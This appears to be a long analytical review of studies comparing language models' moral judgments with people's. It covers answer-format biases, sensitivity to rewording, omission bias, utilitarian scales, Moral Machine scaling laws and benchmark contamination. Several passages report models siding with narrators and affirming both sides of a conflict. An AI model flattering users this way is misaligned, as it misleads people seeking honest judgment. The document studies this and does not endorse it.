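When neutral labels replace "yes" and "no", the two Claude models show little bias towards either verdict, but GPT-5.6-Luna is strongly biased towards affirming. GPT-5.6-Luna looks almost unbiased in yes–no questions, possibly because this bias cancels out a bias against the word "yes". The bias towards affirming appeared with every set of labels that Huang fully tested on this model, at strengths from 0.16 to 0.42.

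Reasoning reduced some of these effects. It brought Sonnet 4.5's total pull 0.70 closer to zero. More reasoning hardly changed GPT-5.6-Luna's total pull, but it reduced the model's preference for affirming from 0.42 to 0.22. Requesting a little reasoning often had no effect because the model did none. At low effort, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 did no reasoning on 99 percent of questions.

The form of the question matters most when a model is nearly undecided. Huang represents this with the formula

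*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± *m*)/*s*)),

where θ is the model's stance, *m* is the strength of the pull and *s* is how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. If *m* and *s* are both 0.2, a model with a stance of zero chooses an action 73 percent of the time in one form and 27 percent in the other. With a stance of 0.8, the figures are 99 and 95 percent. A test made up of easy cases can therefore miss a strong bias, and the dilemmas that divide people may be where it shows most, if models are also less decided on them.

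Despite these effects, the models had fairly stable stances. Huang also had them rate both courses of action on numerical scales, with 24 variations of wording and scale, and their stances varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 on the scale from −1 to 1. In another test, the models stated their decision in their own words and a second model classified it. The tested models committed to one course in 97.5 percent of replies, and two classifying models from different companies agreed on 99.3 percent of the classifications. The median correlation between the free-text and numerical stances was 0.87. The study compares each model with itself, so it doesn't measure the gap between models' judgments and people's, but it suggests that free text or balanced questions would measure that gap better than a single yes–no question.

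### How the story is told

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* extends this kind of test beyond the form of the answer to the whole prompt. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged 2,939 posts from r/AmITheAsshole using the forum's five verdicts. Another model then rewrote each post in 11 ways. Some rewrites changed a trivial detail, such as the weather, some added a persuasive sentence, and others removed the forum's language and retold the story in the first or third person. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and found that all kept the central conflict.

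| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial details | 7.5% |
| Persuasive sentences | 10.8% |
| Retelling in the first or third person | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, just the story | 55.0% |

For comparison, when the models judged the same text three times, at least one verdict differed on 8.3 percent of stories. Trivial details therefore made little or no difference, while the retellings clearly did. The last three rows come from a smaller set of 100 unaltered stories. In the full set used to test procedures, which had 1,200 original and rewritten stories, structured procedures gave the same verdict only 67.6 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.55.

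The researchers conclude that the procedure matters more than the story's wording. This comparison isn't quite fair, because they chose the smaller set to have equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. Two of these verdicts, that everybody is at fault and that nobody is, change especially easily and are uncommon on the forum. The procedure would probably matter less for an ordinary mix of posts. People also didn't judge the rewritten stories, so the study can't show whether a change of narrator affects models more than it affects people.

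### Siding with the narrator

Removing the instructions also consistently shifted verdicts away from blaming the narrator. When models received only the story, the share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. Another 21 percent of answers gave no verdict, but excluding those would raise the share to only about 12 percent. Across all the changes in procedure, 1,715 verdicts switched from blaming the narrator to clearing the narrator, and 395 switched the other way.

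Some of this shift is due to the selection of cases. In half of them, GPT-4.1 had blamed the narrator at least partly under the original procedure, so any new procedure was likely to produce fewer such verdicts. A model also had to convert the free replies into verdicts, which is difficult. Two people who did the same for 100 replies agreed on 66 percent of the five-way verdicts, and on 89 percent when deciding only whether the reply blamed the narrator. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a fourfold drop.

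A second way to look for favouritism is to present both sides of the same conflict. According to *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Cheng and colleagues did this in *ELEPHANT* and found that models affirmed both sides in nearly half of the forum cases. This test needs no human judgments for comparison, since a model that supports whoever is speaking contradicts itself. However, if nobody is at fault, a model can reassure both people and still be consistent.

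When the rewrites replaced a narrator's doubt with a confident line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", verdicts against the narrator rose by 1.9 percentage points, so the models don't simply tell narrators what they want to hear. In one story, a man tries to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea. None of the four models blamed him at first, but three did after he declared himself innocent. Adding that other people had criticized the narrator raised verdicts against him or her by 4.3 points, which may be reasonable, because other people's opinions are evidence.

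The leniency therefore seems to depend on whether the model is giving advice or a formal verdict. People may well be more lenient when giving advice too, since a friend who hears the story is likely to be gentler than a stranger voting on a forum. Comparing a model's free replies with forum votes mixes the effect of the setting with any difference in moral judgment. A fair test would also collect free replies from people and classify both sets in the same way. This objection applies less to Russo and colleagues, who asked for an explicit verdict and still found a bias towards narrators in the original posts.

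### A preference for doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* to study *omission bias*, a tendency to prefer harm that results from doing nothing over harm that results from acting. In their first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, and nine set a person's own interest against the good of a group (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*).

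The models endorsed inaction more than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. They were also more altruistic in the group problems, but mainly when altruism meant doing nothing. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it didn't. A study that included only problems where altruism required no action would have found the models almost perfectly altruistic.

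Cheung and colleagues replicated the bias towards inaction with 474 more people. They also found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse the advice. Both biases appeared again in a third study, which involved 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. According to 404 Media, answers to opposite wordings differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models.

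Huang's results suggest that the two biases should be interpreted differently. The leaning towards "no" varies greatly between newer models, and some have little of it or lean towards "yes". In the models where it was largest, it came almost entirely from the wording and position of the answer options, so it is better described as a fault in the question format than as a moral difference from people. The bias towards inaction is harder to explain this way, because it persisted when Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas.

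A fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. Dolan reports that the chatbot version had both biases, while the base model and Centaur, the version trained on psychology experiments, had neither. This suggests that the biases come from post-training for chatbots, as the similar comparison in SimBench did. But a model whose answers barely depend on the dilemma will also appear unbiased. For a model with a stance of zero in Huang's formula, raising *s* from 0.2 to 1 cuts the difference between the two forms of a question from 46 points to 10, though the pull is just as strong. The base model's result is therefore convincing only if the model could tell the dilemmas apart. Centaur is better evidence, since its training made it better at predicting people's choices.

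### Harm for the greater good

Utilitarians hold that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2024) tested how far models agree with this view, using the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Five are about *impartial beneficence*, such as the claim that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when donating it would do much good. The other four are about *instrumental harm*, such as letting innocent people die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall. The models rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

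Fifteen models from 2023 and 2024 answered each statement 60 times, ten times for each of six versions of the instructions. Some versions reversed the scale so that 7 meant "strongly disagree". Averaging answers from the normal and reversed scales removes a simple preference for high numbers. For example, if a model's opinion is 3 and it always adds one point, it answers 4 on the normal scale. On the reversed scale, its opinion corresponds to 5, so it answers 6, which converts back to 2. The average of 4 and 2 is 3, which matches the model's opinion.

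The human reference is the average for 282 people in an earlier study. The table compares it with five of the models.

| Judge | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models reject instrumental harm and endorse impartial beneficence more strongly than people do. The conclusion about instrumental harm is well supported. After they discarded averages for models whose answers were too inconsistent, 11 remained, of which nine were significantly below people's average and one was significantly above it. The conclusion about impartial beneficence holds for ten of the 14 models with usable averages, but most of those ten were small. GPT-4 matched people almost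 exactly on impartial beneficence, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro endorsed it less than people did.

None of these scores on instrumental harm would be very unusual for an individual. People's scores have a standard deviation of 1.22, so a score of 2.0 is only about one standard deviation below average. But it is unusual for nearly all the models to fall on the same side of the average. If 11 people were each equally likely to be above or below it, ten or more would be below it only about 0.6 percent of the time. The significance tests overstate the precision, though, because the 240 answers behind each model's instrumental harm score concern only four statements. Nine of the models also rated 90 new statements and gave similar averages, but no people rated those statements.

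### Consequences, emotions and relationships

Models break rules less readily than people. To test what would change the models' verdicts, Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, made controlled changes to 302 dilemmas, a collection they call Contextual MoralChoice. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The first variation adds that killing the leader could also prevent further deaths and crimes, the second describes the hostages' terrified screams, and the third replaces the hostages with "your family". GPT-4o wrote the variations and the researchers reviewed them. Not every change suited every dilemma, so there were 269 versions with added consequences, 138 with added emotion and 178 with a closer relationship.

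Twenty-two models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each version 60 times. The questions came in three forms, with the options in both orders, which averages out some of the format effects that Huang measured. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the models usually followed the rule. Nearly all of them became more likely to break it after each kind of change, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that followed rules strictly at first shifted about as much as the others.

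For comparison, 132 people judged 20 of the dilemmas. These involved four moral rules, such as "Do not kill" and "Do your duty". Each person saw only one version of each dilemma. The table shows the average increase in the probability of breaking the rule. The models' figures are simple averages of the published results for the same four rules.

| Change to the dilemma | Models | People | 95% interval for people |
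|---|---|---|---|
| Stated consequences | 0.095 | 0.083 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Emotional description | 0.074 | 0.105 | 0.04 to 0.18 |
| Closer relationship | 0.058 | 0.122 | 0.05 to 0.19 |

Sauter and Schirmer emphasize that the order is reversed, with models responding most to consequences and people responding most to relationships. But the intervals for people overlap almost completely, and each one contains the models' average. The paper's regression on individual answers is similarly inconclusive. Assuming the versions had about equal numbers of answers, the difference between people's responses to relationships and consequences is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The regression also assumes that a change has the same effect in every dilemma, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

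The survey's instructions may also have contributed to the reversal. They told participants to follow their first intuition, which the researchers suggest favours emotion and relationships over calculation. The sample was 86 percent European and 71 percent under 35. The data do support the conclusion that models and people shift in the same direction by roughly similar amounts.

Another claim is that a model can agree with people about the original dilemmas without changing its verdict where people change theirs. OpenHermes 2.5, a small model, matched people's leaning on only 35 percent of the original dilemmas, but its shifts correlated with theirs at 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for emotion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people on 50 percent, but its correlations were lower, at 0.40 for consequences and 0.20 for emotion.

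With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant. The paper's main table lists the best-aligned model from each of six providers, and only 3 of its 18 correlations are that high. Noise in the human data also limits how high any model's correlation could be. If participants were split evenly among the versions of each dilemma, about 33 people judged each version, so chance alone would give the measured shifts a standard deviation of about 0.105. The effect sizes in the paper imply that people's shifts in response to consequences had a standard deviation of 0.106 across dilemmas. Almost all of that variation could be noise, in which case even a perfect predictor would have a correlation near zero. For emotion and relationships, the same calculation gives a maximum correlation of 0.7 to 0.8. The study therefore shows that agreement on the original dilemmas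 doesn't guarantee agreement on the shifts, but it can't establish whether the two are related.

Sauter and Schirmer also showed that they could adjust the size of the shift. They recorded how a small Llama model's internal activity changed when they added consequences, emotion or a relationship to a dilemma. Subtracting the average change while the model answered reduced the shifts to zero or below, and adding more of it increased them. This lowered scores on general tests by 1 to 3 points.

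### Which patterns survive rewording

Models break rules for a better outcome less often than people do, and this is the pattern least likely to be an artefact of wording. It appeared in answers averaged over reversed scales, in answers averaged over different forms of question, and in models from many developers. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer releases from most developers followed rules more strictly than earlier ones. In their survey, people chose to break the rule 57 percent of the time in the original dilemmas. OpenAI's models did so about 29 percent of the time and Anthropic's about 34 percent, though on a larger set of dilemmas.

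It is less clear what the models are avoiding. Refusing to kill the gang's leader follows a rule, avoids causing harm and requires no action, so a preference for any of these would produce the same verdict. Cheung and colleagues found a preference for inaction even when acting broke no rule. That preference can't be the whole explanation, because models also rejected the statements about instrumental harm, where the only task was to agree or disagree. Both results come from models released by 2024, and the leniency towards narrators in free replies comes from models of early 2025.

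Huang's materials could help separate these explanations in newer models. The better outcome sometimes comes from acting and sometimes from doing nothing, and most of the models have already given their decisions in free text. If they still prefer inaction in those replies, the preference can't be due to the words "yes" and "no" or to the order of the options. The dilemmas also come with people's choices from earlier research, which would show whether the models' preference for inaction is stronger than people's.

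## Whether larger models come closer to human judgments

Larger models generally did better in SimBench and STAR, but the benefit of size was less consistent in the 500-item study and the Greatest Good Benchmark. The broadest attempt to measure how quickly the gap between models' and people's judgments shrinks as models grow uses a survey about car crashes.

### The Moral Machine survey

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website chose whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each session had 13 dilemmas. Two focused on each of six features of the potential victims: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The remaining one was entirely random.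 Three more features varied at random throughout: whether sparing a group meant staying on course or swerving, whether its members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

To separate these influences, the researchers calculated the *average marginal component effect* of each feature. This is how much the feature changes the probability that people spare a group, averaged over the combinations of the other features. Suppose that people choose between young and old groups and spare them at these invented rates:

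| Group | If sparing them means staying on course | If sparing them means swerving |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 78% | 72% |
| Old | 28% | 22% |

Being young raises a group's chances of being spared by 50 percentage points in both columns, so the effect of age is 0.50. Staying on course raises them by 6 points in both rows, so the effect of inaction is 0.06. The real figures were 0.49 for age and 0.06 for inaction. Since people must spare one group or the other, an effect of 0.49 means they spared the young about 74.5 percent of the time and the old about 25.5 percent.

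### From nine effects to one distance

Putting the nine effects in a fixed order gives a list of nine numbers, or *vector*, that describes people's priorities. A model that judges enough of these dilemmas has a vector of its own. If *hᵢ* is people's effect for feature *i* and *mᵢ* is the model's, the distance between them is

*D* = √(Σ (*mᵢ* − *hᵢ*)²),

where the sum covers all nine features. If a model's effect is 0.3 too high for age, 0.4 too low for legality and right for everything else, *D* is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

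Choosing by coin flip is a useful baseline. A coin spares every kind of group equally often, so all its effects are zero and its distance from people is the length of the vector of human effects. That length is about 1.1, based on the rounded human effects in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024).

A model that always takes the majority's side can easily end up further from people on *D* than a coin flip, because *D* penalizes one-sided answers. Sparing the young is one of people's three strongest preferences, but a model that always does so has an age effect of 1, which is 0.51 away from people's, while the coin is 0.49 away. The difference is much larger on weaker preferences. On inaction, a model that always stays on course is off by 0.94, while the coin is off by 0.06.

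A low *D* also doesn't show that a model is undecided on the dilemmas that divide people. A model could have an age effect close to 0.49 by sparing the young in three-quarters of the dilemmas and the old in the rest, even if it gave the same answer to each dilemma every time.

### Takemoto's 75 configurations

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, calculated *D* for 75 model configurations, ranging from 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The same model with reasoning on and off counts as two configurations. Most configurations judged 10,000 dilemmas, but those that reasoned at length judged 5,000 because they took longer. Takemoto preferred assistant models to base models, which often fail to give usable answers.

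Distance fell as size increased, with a rank correlation of −0.73. The best-fitting curve was a *power law*,

*D* ∝ *S*^−0.10,

where *S* is the number of parameters and the exponent has a standard error of 0.01. It explained half of the variation (R² = 0.50). Takemoto also observed from the plotted data that the larger models clustered more tightly around the trend.

The earlier study by bin Ahmad and Takemoto covered 52 models and found a weaker correlation of −0.54. This correlation applied only to open models, whose developers release the parameters. A wider range of model sizes could explain part of the later study's stronger correlation, because a trend with the same slope is easier to see over a longer range. The earlier study also found that some updates moved models further from human judgments.

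Larger models also tend to be newer and to come from richer developers, so size may not be the real cause. To check this, Takemoto used *mixed-effects models*, which are statistical models that estimate one overall trend while letting each family of AI models have its own starting level and slope. The families were DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and a group for all other models. The effect of size remained, with an exponent of 0.10 to 0.12 depending on what else the analysis included.

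Adding the release date didn't improve the fit (p = 0.76). In the full analysis, models of a given size were estimated to move about 8 percent further from people each year, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 3 percent closer to 20 percent further. These results give no sign that newer training methods brought models closer, but 95 percent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear. The control for family is also weak, because five groups are few for estimating how slopes vary and the fifth mixes unrelated developers.

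The developers of GPT and Claude don't publish parameter counts, so Takemoto used estimates from a paper about finding errors in clinical notes. If the errors in these estimates are random, the true slope is probably somewhat steeper than the measured one.

### Reasoning helps small models most

Adding reasoning improved the fit (p = 0.007), and letting its effect vary with size improved it again (p = 0.025). With *s* for the base-10 logarithm of the size in billions of parameters, the full analysis estimates that reasoning changes log₁₀ *D* by

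−0.156 + 0.057*s*.

The table converts this into percentages.

| Parameters | Change in *D* with reasoning |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | −30% |
| 10 billion | −20% |
| 100 billion | −9% |
| 1,000 billion | +4% |

The benefit of reasoning disappears at about 550 billion parameters, and the small increase after that is well within the margin of error. Takemoto suggests that very large models already have much of what reasoning adds. The same figures imply that size helps reasoning models less, since a tenfold increase in size cuts *D* by 24 percent for standard models but only 14 percent for reasoning ones.

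Some newer evidence is consistent with reasoning having a small effect in large models. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning on and off. The usual verdict changed on 1 to 9 percent of scenarios, depending on the model. No people judged the scenarios, so the changes could have been towards human judgments or away from them. The average amount of reasoning ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Takemoto's analysis records only whether a model reasons, so it treats such cases as the same.

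In Ng and Kasneci's robot scenarios, reasoning didn't bring the order of the models' preferences closer to people's, but it did make the models' answers less one-sided. That can lower *D* even if a model's priorities stay the same, so the finding is compatible with Takemoto's result.

### Models of the same size can be far apart

Individual models often depart from the average trend. In the analysis that considered only model size, they typically deviated from it by about 24 percent, slightly more than the effect of a tenfold change in size.

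Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, calculated the same distance for 32 open models. The table shows six families.

| Family | Billions of parameters | *D* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 1.58, 1.81, 1.92, 1.80, 1.38, 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 1.59, 1.19, 1.66, 1.34, 0.96, 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | 1.35, 1.05, 1.31 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 1.91, 1.85, 1.42 |
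| Llama 3 | 8, 70 | 0.89, 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 | 1.57, 0.70 |

The largest model in each of these families is closer to people's judgments than the smallest, but the distance does not fall steadily with size. Qwen3 models get further from people up to 4 billion parameters, then come closer. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised the distance of the 8-billion-parameter model from 0.89 to 1.57. Under Takemoto's power law, making the model almost 300 times smaller would have the same effect.

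Of the 32 models, 22 were further from people's judgments than random guessing would be. Noise alone would leave small models at a distance of about 1.1, so their mistakes can't be only noise. They must have preferences that are much stronger than people's or opposite to them.

Kwon and colleagues also showed that *D* can fall without any increase in model size. While the models answered, the researchers randomly disabled a tenth of the links that models use to relate words to one another. This brought 24 of the 32 models closer to people's judgments. For Llama 3.1 70B, *D* fell 22 percent, from 0.70 to 0.55, about as much as the power law predicts for a model ten times larger. Disabling the links probably weakened effects that had been too strong, since random damage is unlikely to have improved the model's grasp of morality. But that can't be the whole explanation, because seven models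 moved further away.

A model with exactly the same priorities as people, but with effects 50% stronger, would have a *D* of 0.55. Another model could have the same *D* because it had some of the priorities wrong. Reporting the correlation between the two vectors alongside *D* would help show which kind of error shrinks as models get larger.

The link with size is also weak in a multilingual version of the survey. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models in 107 languages on the six features of the victims. They compared shares of decisions rather than effects, which halves the distances. Llama 3's distance from people was 0.57 with 8 billion parameters and 0.56 with 70 billion. Llama 2's was 0.83 with 7 billion and 0.91 with 70 billion, and GPT-4 was further from people than GPT-3 (0.81 against 0.64). Choosing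 by coin flip would give a distance of no more than about 0.55 from the worldwide averages, so none of these six models was clearly closer to people than a coin flip. GPT-4o mini, the model furthest from people, tended to give all-or-nothing answers, such as always sparing humans over pets.

### What the exponent means

If *D* is proportional to *S*^−0.10, making a model ten times larger reduces the distance by about 21 percent, since 10^−0.10 is about 0.79. To halve the distance, the number of parameters has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.10) = 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. This factor is very sensitive to the exponent. It would be about 320 for an exponent of 0.12 and 5,800 for an exponent of 0.08, and both exponents are within the margin of error. For reasoning models, whose estimated exponent is 0.063, it would be about 60,000.

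Takemoto's analysis based on model size alone gives an average *D* of 1.39 at 1 billion parameters, 1.11 at 10 billion, 0.89 at 100 billion and 0.71 at 1,000 billion. An average model with 10 billion parameters is about as far from human judgments as random choice is, so about two-fifths of the improvement over this range only brings models level with random choice. If the power law continued to hold, halving *D* again, to about 0.36, would take a model with roughly a quadrillion parameters.

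### The missing floor

The data give little reason to trust the power law that far. Takemoto compared it with three other curves. A straight line (R² = 0.16) and an exponential curve (0.19) fitted badly, but a logarithmic curve, in which each tenfold increase in size subtracts the same amount from *D*, fitted nearly as well as the power law (0.47 against 0.50). That difference is too small to settle which curve is right, and the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the power law's R² refers to variation in the logarithm of *D* and the logarithmic curve's to variation in *D* itself.

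None of the four curves allows the distance to level off above zero. One that does is

*D* = *c* + *aS*^−*b*,

where *c* is a floor that no increase in size can get below. The table compares three curves that all pass through 1.39 at 1 billion parameters and 0.71 at 1,000 billion. The floor of 0.5 is invented.

| Billions of parameters | Power law, no floor | Power law, floor of 0.5 | Logarithmic |
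|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

Within the tested range, the curves are never more than about 0.11 apart, which is less than the usual scatter of individual models, but their forecasts for larger models differ widely. A thousandfold increase from the largest tested size would remove less than a quarter of the remaining distance on the curve with a floor, about half on the curve without one, and nearly all of it on the logarithmic curve. The logarithmic curve must eventually fail, because it would soon fall below zero and a distance can't be negative. *D* has fallen with size across the 75 configurations, but we can't tell from them where it will stop falling.

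### Why human disagreement sets almost no floor

Disagreement among people limits how well any model can do on many measures, but not on *D*. About a quarter of the decisions between young and old favoured the old, so the target is 0.49 instead of 1, and a model can reach it.

Uncertainty in the estimates of people's judgments could still keep *D* above zero, but the estimates draw on so many decisions that this uncertainty is very small. Awad and colleagues report a standard error of 0.0008 for the effect of age and 0.0004 for inaction. If all nine standard errors were 0.001, a model that matched the whole population's effects exactly would have a *D* of about 0.003. The limited number of answers from the model matters more. By a rough calculation, even a perfect model would have a *D* of about 0.06 with 10,000 answers and about 0.09 with 5,000. Human disagreement therefore wouldn't explain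 a *D* that stops falling well above 0.1.

The survey provides a precise target, but it may be the wrong one. Its participants chose to visit the website, and Awad and colleagues warn that they may not represent their countries. Bigman and Gray (2020) make a more basic objection in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They argue that people only seemed to want cars to value some lives above others because the survey used trolley-style dilemmas, and they report several studies with a revised method to support this. If they are right, a model that treated young and old alike would be 0.49 away from people on age in this survey, even though many people would agree with it when asked in another way.

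### How far people are from the average

To judge whether 0.71 is large, we would need to know how far individual people are from the average. A simple calculation from the survey would be misleading because a person who completes one session sees only two dilemmas about age, so their age effect can only be −1, 0 or 1. Even if everyone had average preferences, noise in the six effects for the victims' features would put a typical person at a *D* of at least 1.5. A model at 0.71 would then look closer to the average than most people only because it had answered thousands of questions. Even with 600 dilemmas per person, noise would contribute about 0.2, and researchers would have to subtract it.

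Groups of people are easier to compare. Among the 492,921 participants who gave demographic details, men were less inclined than women to spare female characters, by 0.06, and more inclined to spare humans over pets, by 0.09. Awad and colleagues report that no personal characteristic changed any of the nine effects by as much as 0.1. After adjusting for other characteristics, the distance between men and women across all nine effects is therefore at most 0.3 (0.1 × √9). According to Takemoto's power law, a model would need over 5,000 times as many parameters as the largest one tested to get within 0.3 of the human average.

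Countries differ more. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a strong one for sparing women. They rescaled each effect before forming the clusters, so the clusters don't show how far apart countries are in units of *D*. But the data are public, and someone could calculate each country's distance from the worldwide average in the same way as a model's. If many countries are 0.7 away, the largest models are no more unusual than those countries. If nearly all are within 0.3, the largest models are still much further from the average than most countries.

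### Models of late 2026

Takemoto's data end with models from 2025, and nobody seems to have published the nine effects for the strongest models of late 2026. The closest available evidence is an informal test from October 2026, *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem* (Landes, 2026), which gave 14 systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, many versions of the classic dilemma in which diverting a train kills one person instead of five. Most of these systems are small, fast models that output a choice with a probability instead of text, so the results are little evidence of how the largest models would judge.

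Testing the newest models on the original survey would show whether the distance is still falling. It would be harder to tell whether size was responsible, because developers don't disclose the parameter counts of closed models. Published counts are also becoming harder to interpret. Qwen3.5, one of the models in Madur's study, has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them at a time. The distances that the power law predicts for those two sizes differ by more than a quarter.

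## Whether the gap stops at the level of human disagreement

If models' scores stop improving, one tempting explanation is that the models have learned everything predictable about people's moral judgments and only people's disagreement with one another is left. The argument has five premises, the last two of which are supposed to follow from the ones before them:

1. Human disagreement fixes a best possible score.
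2. Models' scores rise as the models become more capable.
3. Nothing else stops the scores from rising before they reach that limit.
4. So any gap that remains when the scores level off is people's disagreement with one another.
5. So the remaining gap is no fault of the model.

### Which scores have a ceiling

Human disagreement permanently limits some scores but hardly limits others. The table shows the best possible scores for items that split people 70 to 30. The correlations assume that two people's ratings correlate at 0.4.

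| What the model has to match | Three people per item | A thousand people per item |
|---|---|---|
| One random person's verdict | 70% | 70% |
| The majority verdict | 78% | nearly 100% |
| The average rating (correlation) | 0.82 | 0.999 |
| The verdict distribution (average gap) | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Only the limit in the first row remains however many people the researchers ask. The limits in the other rows come from small samples and nearly disappear when the samples are large. The argument therefore fails for any gap measured against a large sample, such as the distance between models and people in the Moral Machine survey.

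The gap could stop at the level of human disagreement when models are scored on how well they match individuals or small panels, but only if the scores level off at the ceiling rather than at the lower human baseline.

### Scores that level off too early

Larger models did better on most of the tests of verdicts, with many exceptions. Size seems to matter less on MoReBench (Chiu et al., 2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning. For each dilemma, professional philosophers wrote criteria, such as whether an answer identifies the people affected, and an AI judge decides which criteria a model's answer meets. When Zhu and Lazar rescored 13 models in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), all of them scored between 63 and 75 out of 100. The version of Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters scored 72.4, slightly more than the version with 397 billion (71.4) and GPT-5.4 (70.2).

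Zhu and Lazar found that this narrow band, which could be mistaken for the level at which philosophers disagree, came from how MoReBench's criteria were written. The benchmark's instructions asked for criteria that most good answers would meet, but many were more specific than that. GPT-5.4 proposed rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, which changed 44 percent of the criteria. The average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 17 and 21 points.

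More general criteria are easier to meet, so some of this rise was inevitable, and it doesn't prove that the models reason well. But it means that the wording of a test can make very different models score about the same. Zhu and Lazar also point out that nobody asked people to write the same analyses, so we can't tell whether the original scores were above or below human level.

Scores on tests of verdicts can stall in similar ways. Suppose a model perfectly predicts how one population judges, but the annotators come from another population, whose majority disagrees on a fifth of the items. If every item splits the annotators 70 to 30, the model matches 70 percent of them on four-fifths of the items and 30 percent on the rest, for an average of 62 percent. A model that otherwise sided with the annotators' majority would also score 62 percent if a prompt format reversed its verdict on a fifth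 of the items, or if post-training left it with a firm but unpopular view on a fifth of them.

A more capable model might still have any of these problems, so scores could level off eight points below the ceiling with no sign of why. To find the cause, researchers have to change one thing at a time. They can balance the wording of the questions, score the same answers against annotators from elsewhere, or compare a model before and after each stage of post-training. The experiments suggest that format, post-training and annotator pools can all affect scores, so the hardest part of the argument to defend is the claim that only human disagreement stops scores from rising.

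### Test items in the training data

Another problem, *contamination*, makes the gap look smaller than it is. A model may have seen the test items during training, possibly along with people's verdicts on them. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 66 of the 69 papers used fixed sets of cases, many of them public, and newer models may have trained on the best-known sets. The posts on r/AmITheAsshole and the comments that judge them are also public.

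A model that has memorized the answers can score above the human ceiling. When the reference is the majority vote of three people on items that split the population 70 to 30, a model that always gives the population's majority answer scores 78 percent. A model that has memorized the labels scores 100 percent, because it has also learned how those three people voted. A score above the ceiling therefore suggests contamination, but partial contamination is harder to notice. If a model would match 70 percent of new labels but has memorized a fifth of the labels in the test, it will score 76 percent, which makes its gap to the ceiling look like two points instead of eight.

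Some researchers try to detect or prevent memorization without changing the cases. Dillion and colleagues checked whether GPT-3.5 had memorized their scenarios, and Russo and colleagues had a model retell forum posts in different words. A retold post may still be close enough to the original for a model to recall the original's verdict, so new cases are safer.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the New York Times. All were published after the release of the GPT-4 model they tested. They note that an earlier comparison with the same column used some dilemmas from the training period of its model, GPT-4o. Choosing dilemmas by date works only for models trained before the dilemmas were published, so researchers need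 new ones for each generation of models. Some of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed generate new dilemmas during the test.

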